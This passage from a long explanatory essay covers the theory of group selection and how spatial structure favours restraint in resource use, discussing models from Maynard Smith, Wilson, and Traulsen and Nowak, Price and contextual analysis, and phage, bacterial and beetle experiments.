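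The break-even size depends on the payoffs. If fitness rose by 5p instead of 2p, the break-even size would be ten. Experiments with language-model agents also vary group size, but they use different payoffs and copying rules, so the figure of four can't be used to predict their results.

### What happens if the groups never mix

Suppose the two groups of ten stay apart and keep growing by the same rules. At first the restrained share of the whole population keeps rising, because the first group grows faster, and it reaches 0.568 after four generations. But the greedy share rises throughout in both groups, and the first group's growth depended on its restrained members. The overall restrained share is back below one half after seven generations, at about a third after ten and under 2% after twenty. By then both groups are almost entirely greedy, so they hardly differ and selection between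 them has nearly stopped.

The assumption that groups can grow without limit favors restraint. *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance* models microbial groups when resources run short. Once all groups are full, births balance deaths in each, and a productive group has no fitness advantage unless dispersal lets its members replace those of smaller groups. In isolated patches that have filled up, greedy members therefore increase their share from the first generation.

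Something has to keep restoring the differences between groups, or remove the greedy groups before they spread their type. If agents formed new groups every generation with F still at 0.36, restrained agents would keep their lead of 0.22 offspring and eventually take over. The main models of group selection differ mostly in how the differences are restored or the greedy groups removed.

### Haystacks and re-mixing groups

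Maynard Smith sketched an early model of selection within and between groups of mice in *Group Selection and Kin Selection* (1964). In the version retold in Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 8: Anatomy of a Model*, a single fertilised female founds a colony in each haystack, and her descendants breed there for several generations. Then all the mice leave, mate across the whole population and found new colonies. Aggressive mice outcompete docile ones within a haystack, but they also slow the colony's growth.

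A founding female carries four copies of the relevant gene, counting both her own and her mate's. In Maynard Smith's model, a single aggressive copy among them is enough to drive out the docile version completely before the mice disperse. Let p be the docile share of the genes in the population. With random mating, a haystack stays docile only with probability p⁴. If a docile haystack sends out K times as many mice as an aggressive one, the docile share after one cycle is

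K·p⁴ / (K·p⁴ + 1 − p⁴)

This is larger than p only if K is greater than (1 + p + p² + p³)/p³. Docile haystacks must send out more than 4 times as many mice even when nearly all the genes are docile, more than 15 times as many when half are, and more than 1,100 times as many when a tenth are. Docility might survive where it is already common, but it has practically no chance of spreading when it is rare.

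*Anatomy of a Model Continued*, the next essay in the same series, calls the assumption of total replacement biased because it makes docility as disadvantageous within groups as possible. That criticism is fair for groups that last one generation, like those in the table, where restraint lost only three or four percentage points. It is less persuasive for groups that stay together for a long time. In the run with no mixing, even the group that started 80% restrained was almost entirely greedy after twenty generations. Maynard Smith's assumption is close to what happens in long-lived groups, but the model becomes much more favorable to docility if the mice leave early.

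David Sloan Wilson's thesis, *A Theory of Group Selection* (1976), which contains his 1975 paper, analyses temporary groups that he called trait-groups. An animal with the trait changes its own fitness by d and that of every other member of its trait-group by f. If the whole population is one group, the trait spreads only when d > f, because an animal must gain more than its rivals do. If every group contains only one type, the trait spreads when d > −(N − 1)·f, where N is the size of the group, which means that the group as a whole must gain. Wilson thought natural populations fall between these two extremes.

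For groups that form at random, Wilson's condition is d > 0, so the trait has to benefit its carrier but may benefit rivals even more. In the example, a restrained agent changes its own fitness by 2/n − 0.5, which is zero when n = 4, in agreement with the break-even size.

If anything makes groups differ more than they would by chance, the trait can spread even when d is negative. In one of Wilson's examples, female insects settle at random and each lays e eggs in her trait-group. The larvae mix freely, and the trait spreads among them if d > −(e − 1)·f. With fifty eggs per female, it can spread even if a larva loses up to 49 times what it gives each of the others. The groups differ this much only because each contains many siblings, but Wilson did not count this as kin selection in the traditional sense, because the larvae of different mothers mingle. He acknowledged in his conclusions that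 at its strongest his process was conceptually identical to kin selection, and that it could not explain any trait that kin selection could not.

### Groups that die out

Another set of models is closer to Wynne-Edwards's original picture. Wilson's thesis lists several from the early 1970s, including those of Richard Levins, of Scott Boorman and Paul Levitt, and of Michael Gilpin. In these models, groups stay in one place for many generations and exchange few migrants. Selection within each group favours heavier use of the resource, even when overuse drives the group extinct. Migrants from surviving groups then recolonise the empty patches.

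The versions differ in where the extinctions happen. Levins studied a large set of similar patches, while Boorman and Levitt studied small groups on the edge of one big stable population. In Gilpin's model, the groups were predators that could wipe out their own prey, which makes it the closest of these to a shared fishery.

Since the greedy type outcompetes the restrained type in every mixed group, purely restrained groups can arise only by chance. A patch may have only restrained founders, or random variation in who breeds may eliminate the greedy type from a very small group. Restraint can therefore evolve in these models only if groups are small and migration is low, because one greedy arrival is enough to start converting a restrained group.

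How low migration must be for restraint to persist depends on how long greedy groups last. When nearly all groups are restrained, greed declines if each greedy group leaves fewer than one successor on average, much as an infection fades out when each patient infects fewer than one other person. Successors include both the groups it converts and the empty patches its migrants settle. Suppose a greedy group lasts 20 generations before it ruins its patch, and its migrants settle no empty patches. If it converts another group once every 30 generations on average, it leaves fewer than one successor and greed declines. If it converts one every ten generations, it leaves two and greed spreads.

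Wilson reported a consensus that group extinction could work mathematically but that the conditions were rarely met in nature.

### Groups that split

In 2006 Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak published a model in which groups reproduce. *Group selection and kin selection* (Lehmann, Keller and colleagues, 2007) describes it. At each step one individual in the population reproduces, and individuals with higher payoffs are more likely to be selected. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and provides a benefit b, which the other members of its group share. When a group grows past a maximum size n, it usually loses a random member. Occasionally it splits in two instead, and another group, chosen at random, disappears, which keeps the number of groups at m.

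Traulsen and Nowak asked when a single helper has a better chance of eventually taking over the population than an individual whose behaviour makes no difference. If there is no migration, many groups and weak selection, the answer is

b/c > 1 + n/m

The benefit must be more than twice the cost with ten groups of ten, but only more than 1.1 times the cost with a hundred groups of ten. When there are few groups, the formula uses m − 2 instead of m.

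The condition follows from the standard result that, in a population of constant size N, a single individual with a small advantage s takes over with a probability of about (1/N)·(1 + N·s/2). Splitting is so rare that one type takes over each group before it splits. A helper must therefore first take over its own group, where its disadvantage of c multiplies its chance by about 1 − n·c/2. Its group must then take over the population of m groups. A group of helpers has an advantage of b − c over the others, which multiplies the chance by about 1 + m·(b − c)/2. For small effects, the product of these two factors is greater than 1 when m·(b − c) > n·c, and dividing by m·c gives the condition.

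Migration makes things harder. If each newborn moves to another group with probability λ, and a group that has outgrown its limit splits with probability q, the full condition is

b/c > 1 + n/m + λ/q

If migration is as likely as splitting, the ratio that helping needs goes up by one.

The model also assumes that there are only two types and that selection is weak. *Multilevel selection in multitype populations* sets up a similar system of m groups with many types and allows strong selection. *Competing metabolic strategies in a multilevel selection model* applies the idea to resource use by comparing an efficient strain, which gets more energy out of each unit of a shared resource, with a wasteful one. In a well-mixed population, the efficient strain has the advantage only where individual and group interests don't conflict, but in a population of groups it also wins over part of the range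 where they do. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (Zandee, Waring and Ringsmuth, 2026), which splits selection into individual and group parts for simulated harvesters, describes the result as strongest when groups are small and migration is rare.

*The cancellation effect at the group level* points out that existing models of group selection, including Traulsen and Nowak's, assume that every group competes equally with every other, regardless of distance. If productive groups compete mainly with productive neighbours, they may gain much less from being productive, which is one reason to study models that represent space explicitly.

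### Two ways to divide one covariance

Nowak presented this model as group selection, a different process from kin selection. Lehmann and colleagues responded by deriving the same condition with the methods of kin selection. One type takes over a group before the group can split or exchange migrants, so the group's members are identical when either happens, and their relatedness is 1. Lehmann and colleagues also analysed a life cycle in which all adults die and all groups divide every generation. The condition had the same form, with the average number of migrants per group in place of λ/q. They expect it to cover simple models of extinction and recolonisation as well, if groups compete at random across the whole population.

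Both methods give the same answer in the two-group example because both start from the covariance between trait and fitness over all twenty agents. Kin selection compares the two types across the population. Restrained agents lose 0.5 through their own restraint and gain 2 × 0.36 from living in more restrained groups, a net advantage of 0.22. Multiplying that by the total variance, 0.25, and dividing by the average number of offspring, 2.25, gives +0.024. Group selection gets the same figure by subtracting the loss within groups, 0.036, from the gain between groups, 0.060.

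Gardner concludes that the decades of argument between the two camps were "largely over nothing". The algebra supports this about the predicted change, but it doesn't settle what each description explains, and many theorists want a description to do more than give the right total. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, reviewed 94 studies of models of group selection, 68 of which discussed the equivalence in substance. Of these, only 12 accepted it without qualification and only 3 rejected it. Another 14 accepted that the two approaches are formally equivalent but held that they explain different things, and the remaining 39 treated the answer as depending on the case. One person made all the classifications, so the exact counts are uncertain, but far more studies took a middle position than fully accepted or rejected the equivalence.

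Part of the disagreement is over what b and c mean. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson claimed in their 2010 paper that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". The rule can fail if b and c are fixed payoffs. For example, if a patch collapses unless at least seven of its ten users hold back, one more restrained user prevents collapse in a group that has six but not in a group that has two, so no single value of b describes the benefit of restraint. Gardner's version avoids this problem by defining b and c as the slopes of the straight lines that best fit the actual fitnesses. The rule then always gives the right direction of change, but b and c may have to be recalculated every generation.

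Groups can be poorly designed even when the term for selection between groups is positive. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* (Gardner, 2015) shows that natural selection reliably improves the average fitness of groups only when there is no selection within them. Otherwise, it may favour traits that make groups less productive. In the two-group example, restraint spreads, but selection within both groups still favours greed.

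### Fast deer and the rival method

Williams's herd of fast deer illustrates a problem with the Price split. Suppose fast deer leave two offspring, slow deer leave one, and no deer affects any other. There are two herds of ten, one with eight fast deer and the other with two. The first herd leaves more offspring, so fitness and speed vary together across herds. The Price equation therefore gives +0.060 for selection between groups, the same as in the restraint example, although the herds differ in offspring only because each deer's own speed affects how many it leaves.

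Contextual analysis, a method that biologists adapted from the social sciences in the 1980s, handles this case better. It models each individual's fitness using two slopes, one for the individual's own trait and one for the average trait of its group. Group selection is present only if the group average still affects fitness after accounting for the individual's own trait. For the deer, the group slope is zero. For the restrained agents, the group slope is +2 and the individual slope is −0.5. In Hamilton's rule, the benefit is 2 and the cost is 0.5, so contextual analysis divides up the change the same way kin selection does.

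Contextual analysis has a weakness too: it can show group selection even when no group outproduces another. Suppose each valley has room for only ten deer, so both herds leave the same number of survivors. Biologists call this soft selection, and *Soft Selection, Hard Selection, Kin Selection, and Group Selection* (Wade, 1985) uses covariances to relate it to the other kinds. A fast deer now does worse in a herd of fast deer, because it competes with them for places. Contextual analysis treats this as group selection against speed, whereas the Price split gives zero for selection between groups.

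| | Price: between groups | Price: within groups | Contextual: group average | Contextual: own trait | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained agents | +0.060 | −0.036 | +0.080 | −0.056 | +0.024 |
| Fast deer | +0.060 | +0.107 | 0 | +0.167 | +0.167 |
| Fast deer, equal herds | 0 | +0.111 | −0.063 | +0.174 | +0.111 |

Gardner rejects contextual analysis as a theory of group selection because it measures the success of individuals, not groups. Martins and Nomura think that either contextual analysis or the Price split can be right, depending on what produced the differences in fitness. In studies of restraint, contextual analysis is the better way to test whether an agent does better because its neighbours hold back. The Price split is better at showing whether restrained groups contribute more to the next generation, which they must do if restraint is to last.

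*The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations* applied contextual analysis to living animals in an experiment on male mating behaviour. It found selection for aggression within groups and against it between groups. Aggressive males got the largest share of matings in their own group but made the group less productive. The groups were isolated from one another, so the result describes a population with a rigid structure.

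Neither method can detect a cause that is missing from the data. Gardner warns that a trait may seem to be favoured because its carriers are in better condition or live in better places. Suppose restraint has no effect on the resource, but the first patch is richer, so its members each leave 1.6 extra offspring while members of the second leave 0.4. Restrained agents then leave 2.6 and 1.4 offspring and greedy ones 3.1 and 1.9, exactly as in the original example. Under both methods, restraint would appear to provide a benefit that came from the patches. Gardner's remedy is to compare only individuals in similar circumstances, which is impossible with one rich patch and one poor one. Swapping the two groups would show whether restraint was the cause, because if it was not, the extra offspring would stay with the richer patch.

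## How local depletion and limited movement favour restraint

Theorists who model haystacks, puddles or splitting groups set the boundaries between groups in advance, but many organisms live in populations without such boundaries. A parasite, a plant or a microbe uses the resources next to it and leaves most of its offspring nearby. This can be enough for relatives to form clusters, and for clusters that overuse their resources to die out before they spread.

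Most work on this concerns pathogens, which live off a supply of healthy hosts. All strains share this supply, so when one kills a host, the others lose it. A restrained strain infects or kills more slowly than it could. Biologists usually call such a strain "prudent", as in "prudent predation".

### How greed starves its own descendants

*Eco-Evolutionary Feedback in Host-Pathogen Spatial Dynamics* (Stacey, Gros and Bar-Yam, 2018) simulates hosts and consumers on a square grid. A consumer can represent a predator or an infected host. Each site is empty or holds one host or one consumer. At every step, a host spreads into each neighbouring empty site with probability 0.1. A consumer takes over each neighbouring host with probability τ, its transmissibility, and dies with probability 0.2, leaving an empty site. Hosts die only when a consumer takes them over.

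Consumers pass τ on to their offspring, with occasional small mutations. In the same surroundings, a consumer with a higher τ always leaves more offspring, and its life is no shorter. If the simulation reshuffles all consumers at each step, so that they face the same average conditions, τ rises towards its maximum of 1. Without reshuffling, the average τ on the grid settles at about 0.33, whether it starts above or below that level.

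Suppose a mutant with τ = 0.45 appears among consumers with τ = 0.33. At first it is surrounded by hosts that its less greedy neighbours have not yet taken, and it takes them faster. Its offspring settle next to it, so after a few generations most of its descendants live next to one another. By then they have used up most of the hosts around them.

The difference in τ matters more once consumers are crowded together. If a consumer gets its chance to spread before its chance of dying in each step, a host beside one consumer outlives it about 29% of the time when τ is 0.33 and 20% when τ is 0.45. A host beside two consumers outlives both about 8% of the time at the lower τ and 4% at the higher. A cluster of greedy consumers, with the higher τ, therefore leaves about half as many surviving hosts to breed into the gaps. Its members can spread faster than other consumers, but they run out of hosts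 nearby and die without spreading further.

New hosts spread from places where enough hosts survived. The consumers there tend to have been less greedy, so the descendants of restrained consumers are the ones nearby when the hosts return. The early generations of a greedy strain deprive the later ones of resources, much as a tree can shade its own seedlings. Stacey and colleagues call this descendant-shading, and other biologists call it self-shading.

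Restraint also has a limit. A calculation that ignores space suggests that consumers could sustain themselves with τ as low as 0.05, since four neighbours times 0.05 equals the death rate of 0.2. The lowest τ in the evolving population was about four times that. Consumers on the grid need a higher τ because some of their neighbouring sites are empty or already taken.

### A lead that lasts for 74 generations

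To see how greedy strains fail, Stacey and colleagues injected mutants with τ = 0.45 into established populations with τ = 0.33 and recorded how long their descendants lasted. For tens of generations, the greedy strain was more likely to survive than an injected strain with the residents' τ, but after about 74 generations it was less likely to. In 10,000 attempts, the greedy strain never took over.

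Biologists usually judge whether a mutant can spread by its invasion fitness, the rate at which its numbers grow while it is still rare. Stacey and colleagues found that using this measure on the grid leads to the wrong conclusion, because a greedy strain grows quickly at first but later runs out of hosts. After 50 generations of the simulation, the greedy strain would appear to be winning.

The delay also makes restraint harder to distinguish from self-interest. A consumer with τ = 0.33 has fewer offspring during its lifetime than it could have had, but its lineage does better over 100 generations as a result. Natural selection can act on this long-term outcome without any consumer anticipating it, but only if the greedy strain's descendants still live in the area that strain depleted.

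The researchers tested that condition by swapping the positions of isolated consumers with matching surroundings, such as a greedy consumer and a resident that each had three hosts and one empty site beside them. Each swap left the immediate surroundings of every site statistically unchanged. Swapping let consumers escape the shortage that their ancestors had caused, and 1,425 of 10,000 greedy invasions succeeded. The effect became detectable when the simulation carried out about a quarter of the possible swaps, and levelled off at around nine tenths.

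Restraint needs distance between sites as well as few neighbours. Stacey and colleagues also ran the model on a network in which every site had four neighbours, as on the grid, but the links were drawn at random. On this network, 2,233 of 10,000 greedy invasions succeeded, and swapping made no measurable difference. With 62,500 sites, a typical pair is about ten steps apart on a random network and more than 100 steps apart on a 250 by 250 grid. A greedy strain on the random network can therefore keep reaching fresh hosts before the shortage affects it.

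### What mixing removes

Lion and Boots (2010), in *Are parasites “prudent” in space?*, worked out how much of a strain's success depends on its surroundings. They considered a rare mutant strain in a network of hosts where another strain is already established. The number of hosts that carry the mutant grows at a rate, per infected host, of

λ = β·[(1 − P)·q + P·σ·p] − m

Here β is the transmission rate and m is the rate at which infections end through recovery or death. P is the share of transmission that goes to distant hosts, and σ is the chance that the parasite survives the journey. Healthy hosts occupy a share p of all sites and a share q of the sites next to a host with the mutant strain.

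The established strain holds steady, so for that strain λ is zero and the expression in square brackets equals m/β. If the mutant differs from it only slightly, the mutant's growth rate is approximately

Δλ = (m/β)·Δβ − Δm + (1 − P)·β·Δq

The first two terms would be the same without spatial structure. Together they give the gain from faster transmission minus the loss from shorter infections. The third term is the effect of local competition. Δq is negative if the mutant's neighbourhood has fewer healthy hosts than the established strain's.

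For example, let β = 2 and m = 1, and suppose all transmission is local, so that half the sites around an infected host hold healthy hosts. A greedy mutant transmits 10% faster, but its infections end 5% sooner. The first two terms give it an advantage of 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. If the share of healthy hosts in its neighbourhood drops from 50% to 47.5%, the third term is −0.05, which cancels the advantage. When half of transmission goes to distant hosts, the drop must be twice as large to cancel it.

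In a fully mixed population, P is 1 and the third term is zero. The mutant still uses up hosts, but its descendants can end up anywhere, so the shortage affects all strains equally. The same happens in Hardin's pasture, where a herdsman who adds an animal gets all of the gain but bears only part of the loss.

Even then, evolution need not favour the fastest possible transmission. A parasite that kills its host quickly also cuts short its own chance to spread. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, describe the standard theory, in which a parasite's success in a simple epidemic is

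R₀ = β·S / (μ + ν + γ)

where S is the density of healthy hosts, μ is their ordinary death rate, ν is the extra death rate from the infection (its virulence) and γ is the recovery rate. If faster transmission brings higher virulence, R₀ can peak at a moderate level of both. A parasite at that peak is behaving like the patient owner of a lake, since a greedier strain would do worse by its own reckoning. Low virulence in nature is therefore no proof of restraint. It is no proof of the trade-off either, as Stacey and colleagues point out, because limited movement can also produce it, and Cressler and colleagues report that direct demonstrations of the trade-off are surprisingly uncommon.

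### Relatives compete for the same hosts

Limited movement keeps relatives close together, which seems to favour restraint because the hosts that a restrained parasite spares are left for its relatives. But it also makes relatives compete, and any strain that does well crowds its own neighbourhood. The size of the local term in Lion and Boots's equation depends on relatedness, which they measure as the chance that a neighbour of a host with the mutant strain also has that strain.

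They found that this competition cancels the benefit of restraint in the simplest disease model, where no host is born or dies and recovered hosts can catch the disease again at once. A greedy strain crowds its relatives by infecting more of their neighbours, while a restrained strain does so by keeping its hosts infected for longer. These effects are proportionally equal, so local competition reduces the advantage of whichever strain would win in a mixed population but never reverses it. In simulations, too, the parasites evolved to exploit their hosts about as much as they would have with full mixing.

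The result changes when hosts die and healthy ones breed into the empty sites next to them. Faster transmission now does additional harm to a pathogen's relatives that longer infection doesn't, and strains with purely local transmission evolve to be less virulent than strains in a mixed population. The effect depends on how many sites around an infected host are empty, and it disappears if hosts breed so fast that gaps fill immediately. Lion and Boots also expect restraint in diseases with few host births and deaths if infection brings long-lasting immunity. In both cases, overuse leaves a lasting gap, because death or immunity removes a host from the supply for a long time, whereas a host that recovers and becomes susceptible again can be reinfected straight away.

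A small amount of travel between distant places may reduce restraint more than complete mixing would. In the model with host births, virulence was highest at an intermediate level of long-distance transmission, and over a wide range of levels it was higher than in a fully mixed population. Long-distance transmission lets a parasite reach hosts that its relatives have not infected, and it also makes the parasite's neighbours less closely related to it.

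Lion and Boots interpret this as kin selection, consistent with Hamilton's rule. They derive their formulas by tracking pairs of neighbouring sites and assuming that mutations have small effects. Stacey and colleagues think this kind of calculation can fail. Their swapping test is good evidence for that, because the swaps preserved pair statistics but still let greedy strains invade. Their mutants were also more than a third more transmissible than the residents, which is a large effect. The two studies agree about the direction of selection when transmission is purely local and hosts are replaced slowly, but disagree about whether a formula based on near neighbours can predict how a particular invasion will end.

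### Phages in wells and a virus in stiff food

In 2006 Benjamin Kerr and three colleagues used living organisms to test the effect of movement. They grew the bacterium *Escherichia coli* together with T4, a phage (a virus that infects bacteria), in a large network of small wells. Populations in single wells often died out, but the community lasted because migrants from other wells recolonised the empty ones. Migrants came only from neighbouring wells in some networks and could come from any well in others.

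Greedy phages displaced restrained ones when they shared a well, but restrained phages produced more new phages when they had a well to themselves. The restrained type came to dominate when migration was restricted, and the greedy type did when it was unrestricted. The explanation is the same as on the grid. When phages migrate only between neighbouring wells, a greedy phage that has destroyed the bacteria in its own well is likely to have neighbours that have done the same. When phages can migrate between any wells, greedy ones keep reaching wells with plenty of bacteria, including those that restrained phages have kept productive. The experimenters changed the pattern of migration and kept the organisms the same, so the results are strong evidence that the pattern itself can decide which type wins.

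Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues (2010), in *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations*, found that mutations at a single place in the phage's DNA, the rI locus, made it more virulent. These mutations were more common under unrestricted migration, and they were enough to explain why the phages that competed best were also the least productive. A single mutation can therefore turn a restrained phage into a greedy one, so restraint under restricted migration had to survive even though greedy mutants could easily arise.

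Mike Boots and M. Mealor instead restricted movement by stiffening the food that Indian meal moth larvae live in. They studied a virus that infects the larvae. Stiffer food slowed the larvae down, so an infected larva met fewer others from farther away. In the stiffest food, the virus evolved to be less infectious. In later work, the moth's larvae also evolved lower rates of cannibalism in environments where they dispersed less.

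Air travel may give rise to more infectious forms of some diseases, as National Geographic's *Viruses evolve to be more infectious in well-connected populations* warned on the basis of the 2007 virus experiment, but this doesn't follow for all diseases. Where people are replaced slowly, as in a rich country, Lion and Boots expect local transmission to restrain only parasites that leave long-lasting immunity. Other human diseases may have little restraint for travel to undo.

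The experiment also measured only infectivity, so it can't show whether the less infectious virus did less harm to each host. Cressler and colleagues complain that experimenters seldom measure the traits in the theory and that theorists seldom model the traits experimenters can measure.

### Phage lambda on an undisturbed plate

Berngruber, Lion and Gandon (2015), in *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies*, measured how much mixing benefits a virus that kills more of its hosts. The virus they used, phage lambda, can reproduce either by killing a bacterium and releasing new viruses or by inserting itself into the bacterium's DNA, where it is copied whenever the cell divides. Ordinary lambda kills about 40% of the cells it newly infects and inserts itself into the DNA of the rest, while a mutant form kills 96%.

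The researchers put equal numbers of cells infected with each type of virus onto a film of healthy bacteria, then transferred the resulting mixture to a fresh film on three consecutive days. They left some films undisturbed and shook others for 30 seconds, for 24 hours, or for 24 hours under a layer of liquid. Fluorescent markers in two colours showed where each type had spread. On the undisturbed films, the infection grew outwards in a ring that split into sectors, each with a single type, and large areas stayed healthy. On the films shaken for 24 hours under liquid, the types were thoroughly mixed.

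| Treatment of the film | What the infection looked like | Success of the greedy mutant relative to ordinary lambda |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | Sectors with one type each | Fell about 100-fold in the first day |
| Shaken for 30 seconds | Clusters dominated by one type | Intermediate, rising over the three days |
| Shaken for 24 hours | No clusters, some structure left | Intermediate |
| Shaken for 24 hours in liquid | Fully mixed | Rose about 5-fold in the first day |

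The two extremes differ about 500-fold, although the treatment changed only how the cells were arranged. Local depletion probably does not explain the whole difference. A bacterium that carries ordinary lambda is largely immune to infection by a second virus, and when it divides, it surrounds itself with immune copies that keep the greedy mutant out. The restrained phage therefore protected its hosts as well as sparing them. Fish that a restrained user leaves in a lake have no such protection, so a greedy user can still take them.

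Berngruber and colleagues also modelled the epidemic. In their model, the greedy mutant gains on the restrained strain at first under every level of mixing, because fast transmission is an advantage while healthy hosts are plentiful. Once healthy hosts become scarce, the restrained strain recovers, even in a mixed population. Less mixing makes the mutant's early gain much smaller. In the laboratory, moving the viruses onto fresh bacteria every day probably kept the well-mixed epidemics in the phase when the greedy mutant has the advantage. Refilling a resource from outside may favour greedy users for as long as the refilling continues.

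In the model, space benefits the greedy strain in one way. Its surviving hosts can divide into the gaps left by the cells it kills, carrying the virus with them. This effect was very small early in the epidemic, when the two strains differed most in how fast they spread.

### When scarce hosts favour fast killing

Limited movement makes hosts scarce around an infection and neighbouring parasites more closely related. Leggett, Wild and colleagues (2017) separated these two effects in *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations*. They used another phage and its bacterium, with phage strains from an earlier experiment. Some strains took about 29 minutes to burst a cell and others took about 37. The fast killers had an advantage inside a cell infected by both types, but they spread less well to new cells.

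The researchers set up 24 populations of viruses, each spread across 12 wells. In half of the populations, each well held a single strain, which made relatedness high. In the rest, each well held one fast and one slow strain. They grew the viruses for either 8 or 24 hours before each transfer, because hosts run short over the longer period. At each transfer, they pooled the viruses from all of a population's wells and started new wells from the mixture, so more productive wells contributed more. After about 20 phage generations, the viruses that had run short of hosts killed them in about 28 minutes, whether or not strains had shared wells. The viruses evolved to kill more slowly, in about 31 minutes, where hosts were plentiful and each well held a single strain.

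Leggett and colleagues interpret the fast killers as prudent in one sense, since they transmit less. But the fast killers do not meet the stricter test of restraint, which is whether an agent gives something up to its rivals. They beat slow killers inside a shared cell and multiplied faster over 24 hours, when hosts ran short. The experiment started with strains in which fast killing and low transmission already went together, so it can't show what would have evolved if the two traits could vary separately. It does show that scarcity alone is not enough to favour slow exploitation. High relatedness made a difference here only when there were still hosts to conserve.

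### How a third competitor can punish greed

A fast-growing strain can also suffer from its effects on other species. In *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community* (2011), Nahum, Harding and Kerr studied this with three kinds of *E. coli*, each of which beats one of the others and loses to the third. Producers make toxins called colicins, which kill sensitive cells. Resistant cells survive colicins and outgrow producers because they don't use resources to make toxins. Sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones because resistance comes from changes to surface proteins that cells also use to take in food.

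If the resistant strain evolves to grow faster, it displaces producers more quickly, leaving fewer of them to kill sensitive cells. The sensitive cells then multiply and displace the resistant ones.

This alone doesn't favour restraint, because if slow and fast resistant cells live side by side, both suffer from the surge of sensitive cells and the fast ones still outgrow the slow ones. Limited movement changes the outcome by keeping each type mostly in its own patches. A patch of fast resistant cells displaces the producers around it and is soon overrun by sensitive cells, while a patch of slow ones lasts longer.

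Nahum and colleagues tested this in plates of 96 wells. Every 12 hours they diluted each well into fresh food and moved some cells between wells. They ran five replicates of each of three treatments: all three strains with migration only between neighbouring wells, all three strains with migration between any wells, and the resistant strain alone with migration only between neighbouring wells. At the end, they took eight resistant samples from each population and had them compete against their common ancestor.

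The resistant cells from the first treatment were significantly weaker competitors than those from either of the other two. Restraint therefore depended on both limited movement and the presence of the other two strains. The researchers checked whether those cells had had less time to evolve and found no significant difference in the number of cell divisions. The slow spread of new mutants through the wells can't fully explain the result either, because migration was also restricted in the treatment with the resistant strain alone, which produced the strongest competitors.

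In simulations, shuffling the wells that held only resistant cells, while leaving everything else in place, led to faster growth. In another version, a population of resistant cells occupied the same changing pattern of patches as in a full community, but its growth had no effect on which patches died. Growth stayed relatively slow over 100 cycles, which shows that splitting a population into patches delays the spread of fast types. By 400 cycles, however, growth was as fast as in the shuffled version. Restraint lasted only if faster-growing patches were more likely to die.

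The researchers inferred slow growth from measurements of competitive ability. They also chose the resistant strain because resistance had slowed its growth, and it was likely to evolve faster growth to compensate. The result is therefore stronger evidence that limited movement and a third competitor can hold back an increase in greed than that they can turn a greedy population into a restrained one.

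### Fast feeders and efficient feeders

Microbes face a related trade-off in how they use food. Fermenting sugar is very fast but yields only about two units of usable energy per molecule, while burning it with oxygen is slower but yields around 30. Cells that burn sugar with oxygen therefore grow more from a limited supply, but when they share that supply with fermenting cells, the fermenting cells take a larger share.

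Suppose a droplet contains 1,000 units of sugar. An efficient cell eats one unit an hour and needs two units to produce a daughter. A fast cell eats five units an hour and needs five, so it multiplies twice as quickly. An efficient cell that starts alone in the droplet produces 500 new cells by the time the sugar runs out, and a fast cell that starts alone produces 200. If one of each starts in the droplet, the fast cell produces about 195 and the efficient cell about 13.

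Efficient cells win easily when each droplet has one founder and the cells later compete for new droplets. With two founders drawn at random from an evenly mixed population, an efficient cell leaves an average of about 132 descendants and a fast one about 148, so the fast cells win. As with the phages, restraint depends on whether the food that a cell saves goes to its own descendants. But sugar in a droplet doesn't regrow, so efficient feeding only makes a fixed supply go further, whereas sparing hosts or fish also lets the supply renew itself.

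### When users move towards richer places

Bacteria on a plate and larvae in stiff food have little control over where they go, but animals, fishing boats and many artificial agents can leave a depleted place for a better one, and the places themselves may differ. *Metapopulation heterogeneities in host mobility, productivity, and immunocompetency always increase virulence* (2024) models pathogens whose hosts live in many local populations. When these populations differ at random in how much the hosts move, how fast they breed or how many the place can support, more virulent and more infectious pathogens evolve than in a uniform landscape. Differences between places therefore don't favour restraint as limited movement does, even though both divide a population into unlike parts.

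Host movement can have the same effect as pathogen movement. *Effect of resistant compartment on pathogen strategy in partially migratory populations* (2025) models a population in which some hosts migrate and others stay. Making migration less harmful to infected hosts led to higher virulence, presumably because a larger share of the population then migrated.

In *Spatial Pattern Formation in Eco-Evolutionary Games with Environment-Driven Motion*, Yao and Cooney (2025) model harvesters who tend to move towards places where the environment is better. Low-effort harvesters are restrained, while high-effort harvesters deplete the environment faster. An index between 0 and 1 describes the quality of the environment at each point, and both types earn more where it is higher. Harvesters reproduce faster when they earn more and die faster where they are crowded. Environmental quality also spreads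 from good places to poor ones.

If low-effort harvesters respond more strongly to environmental quality than high-effort ones, an evenly spread population can break up into clusters. A slightly better spot attracts more low-effort harvesters, who deplete it less than the others would, so it improves further and attracts still more of them. Within the clusters, the environment is better, restraint is more common and harvesters earn more on average. Movement destroyed assortment in the phage experiments, but here it creates assortment because the restrained harvesters move towards the same spots.

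The whole population can still end up worse off. For some settings, Yao and Cooney found that average environmental quality, average earnings and the total number of harvesters were all lower than without spatial movement. This is probably because low-effort harvesters crowd into the good places and leave the rest to high-effort ones. Looking only at the thriving clusters would therefore overstate the condition of the resource as a whole.

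The model also leaves out the local extinction of greedy harvesters, which protects restraint on the grid and in the wells. Yao and Cooney assume that the environment never runs out completely, even if every harvester is greedy, so greedy harvesters can persist on poor ground. Clusters of restraint may form under these conditions, but no local extinction opens up ground around them for restrained harvesters to take over.

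## Breeding from whole groups of beetles and hens

In the experiments with phages and bacteria, groups succeeded or failed because of what they did to their own surroundings. An experimenter can also choose directly which groups breed, making selection between groups much stronger than it usually is in nature. Michael Wade, an American evolutionary biologist, did this in the 1970s with the red flour beetle, *Tribolium castaneum*. The beetles live and breed in flour and eat one another's eggs.

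### Large colonies and small colonies

Wade described the experiment in *Group Selection among Laboratory Populations of Tribolium* (1976). Each treatment had 48 colonies, and each colony began with 16 adults. After 37 days he counted the adults in every colony and used some of them to found the next 48 colonies, again with 16 adults each.

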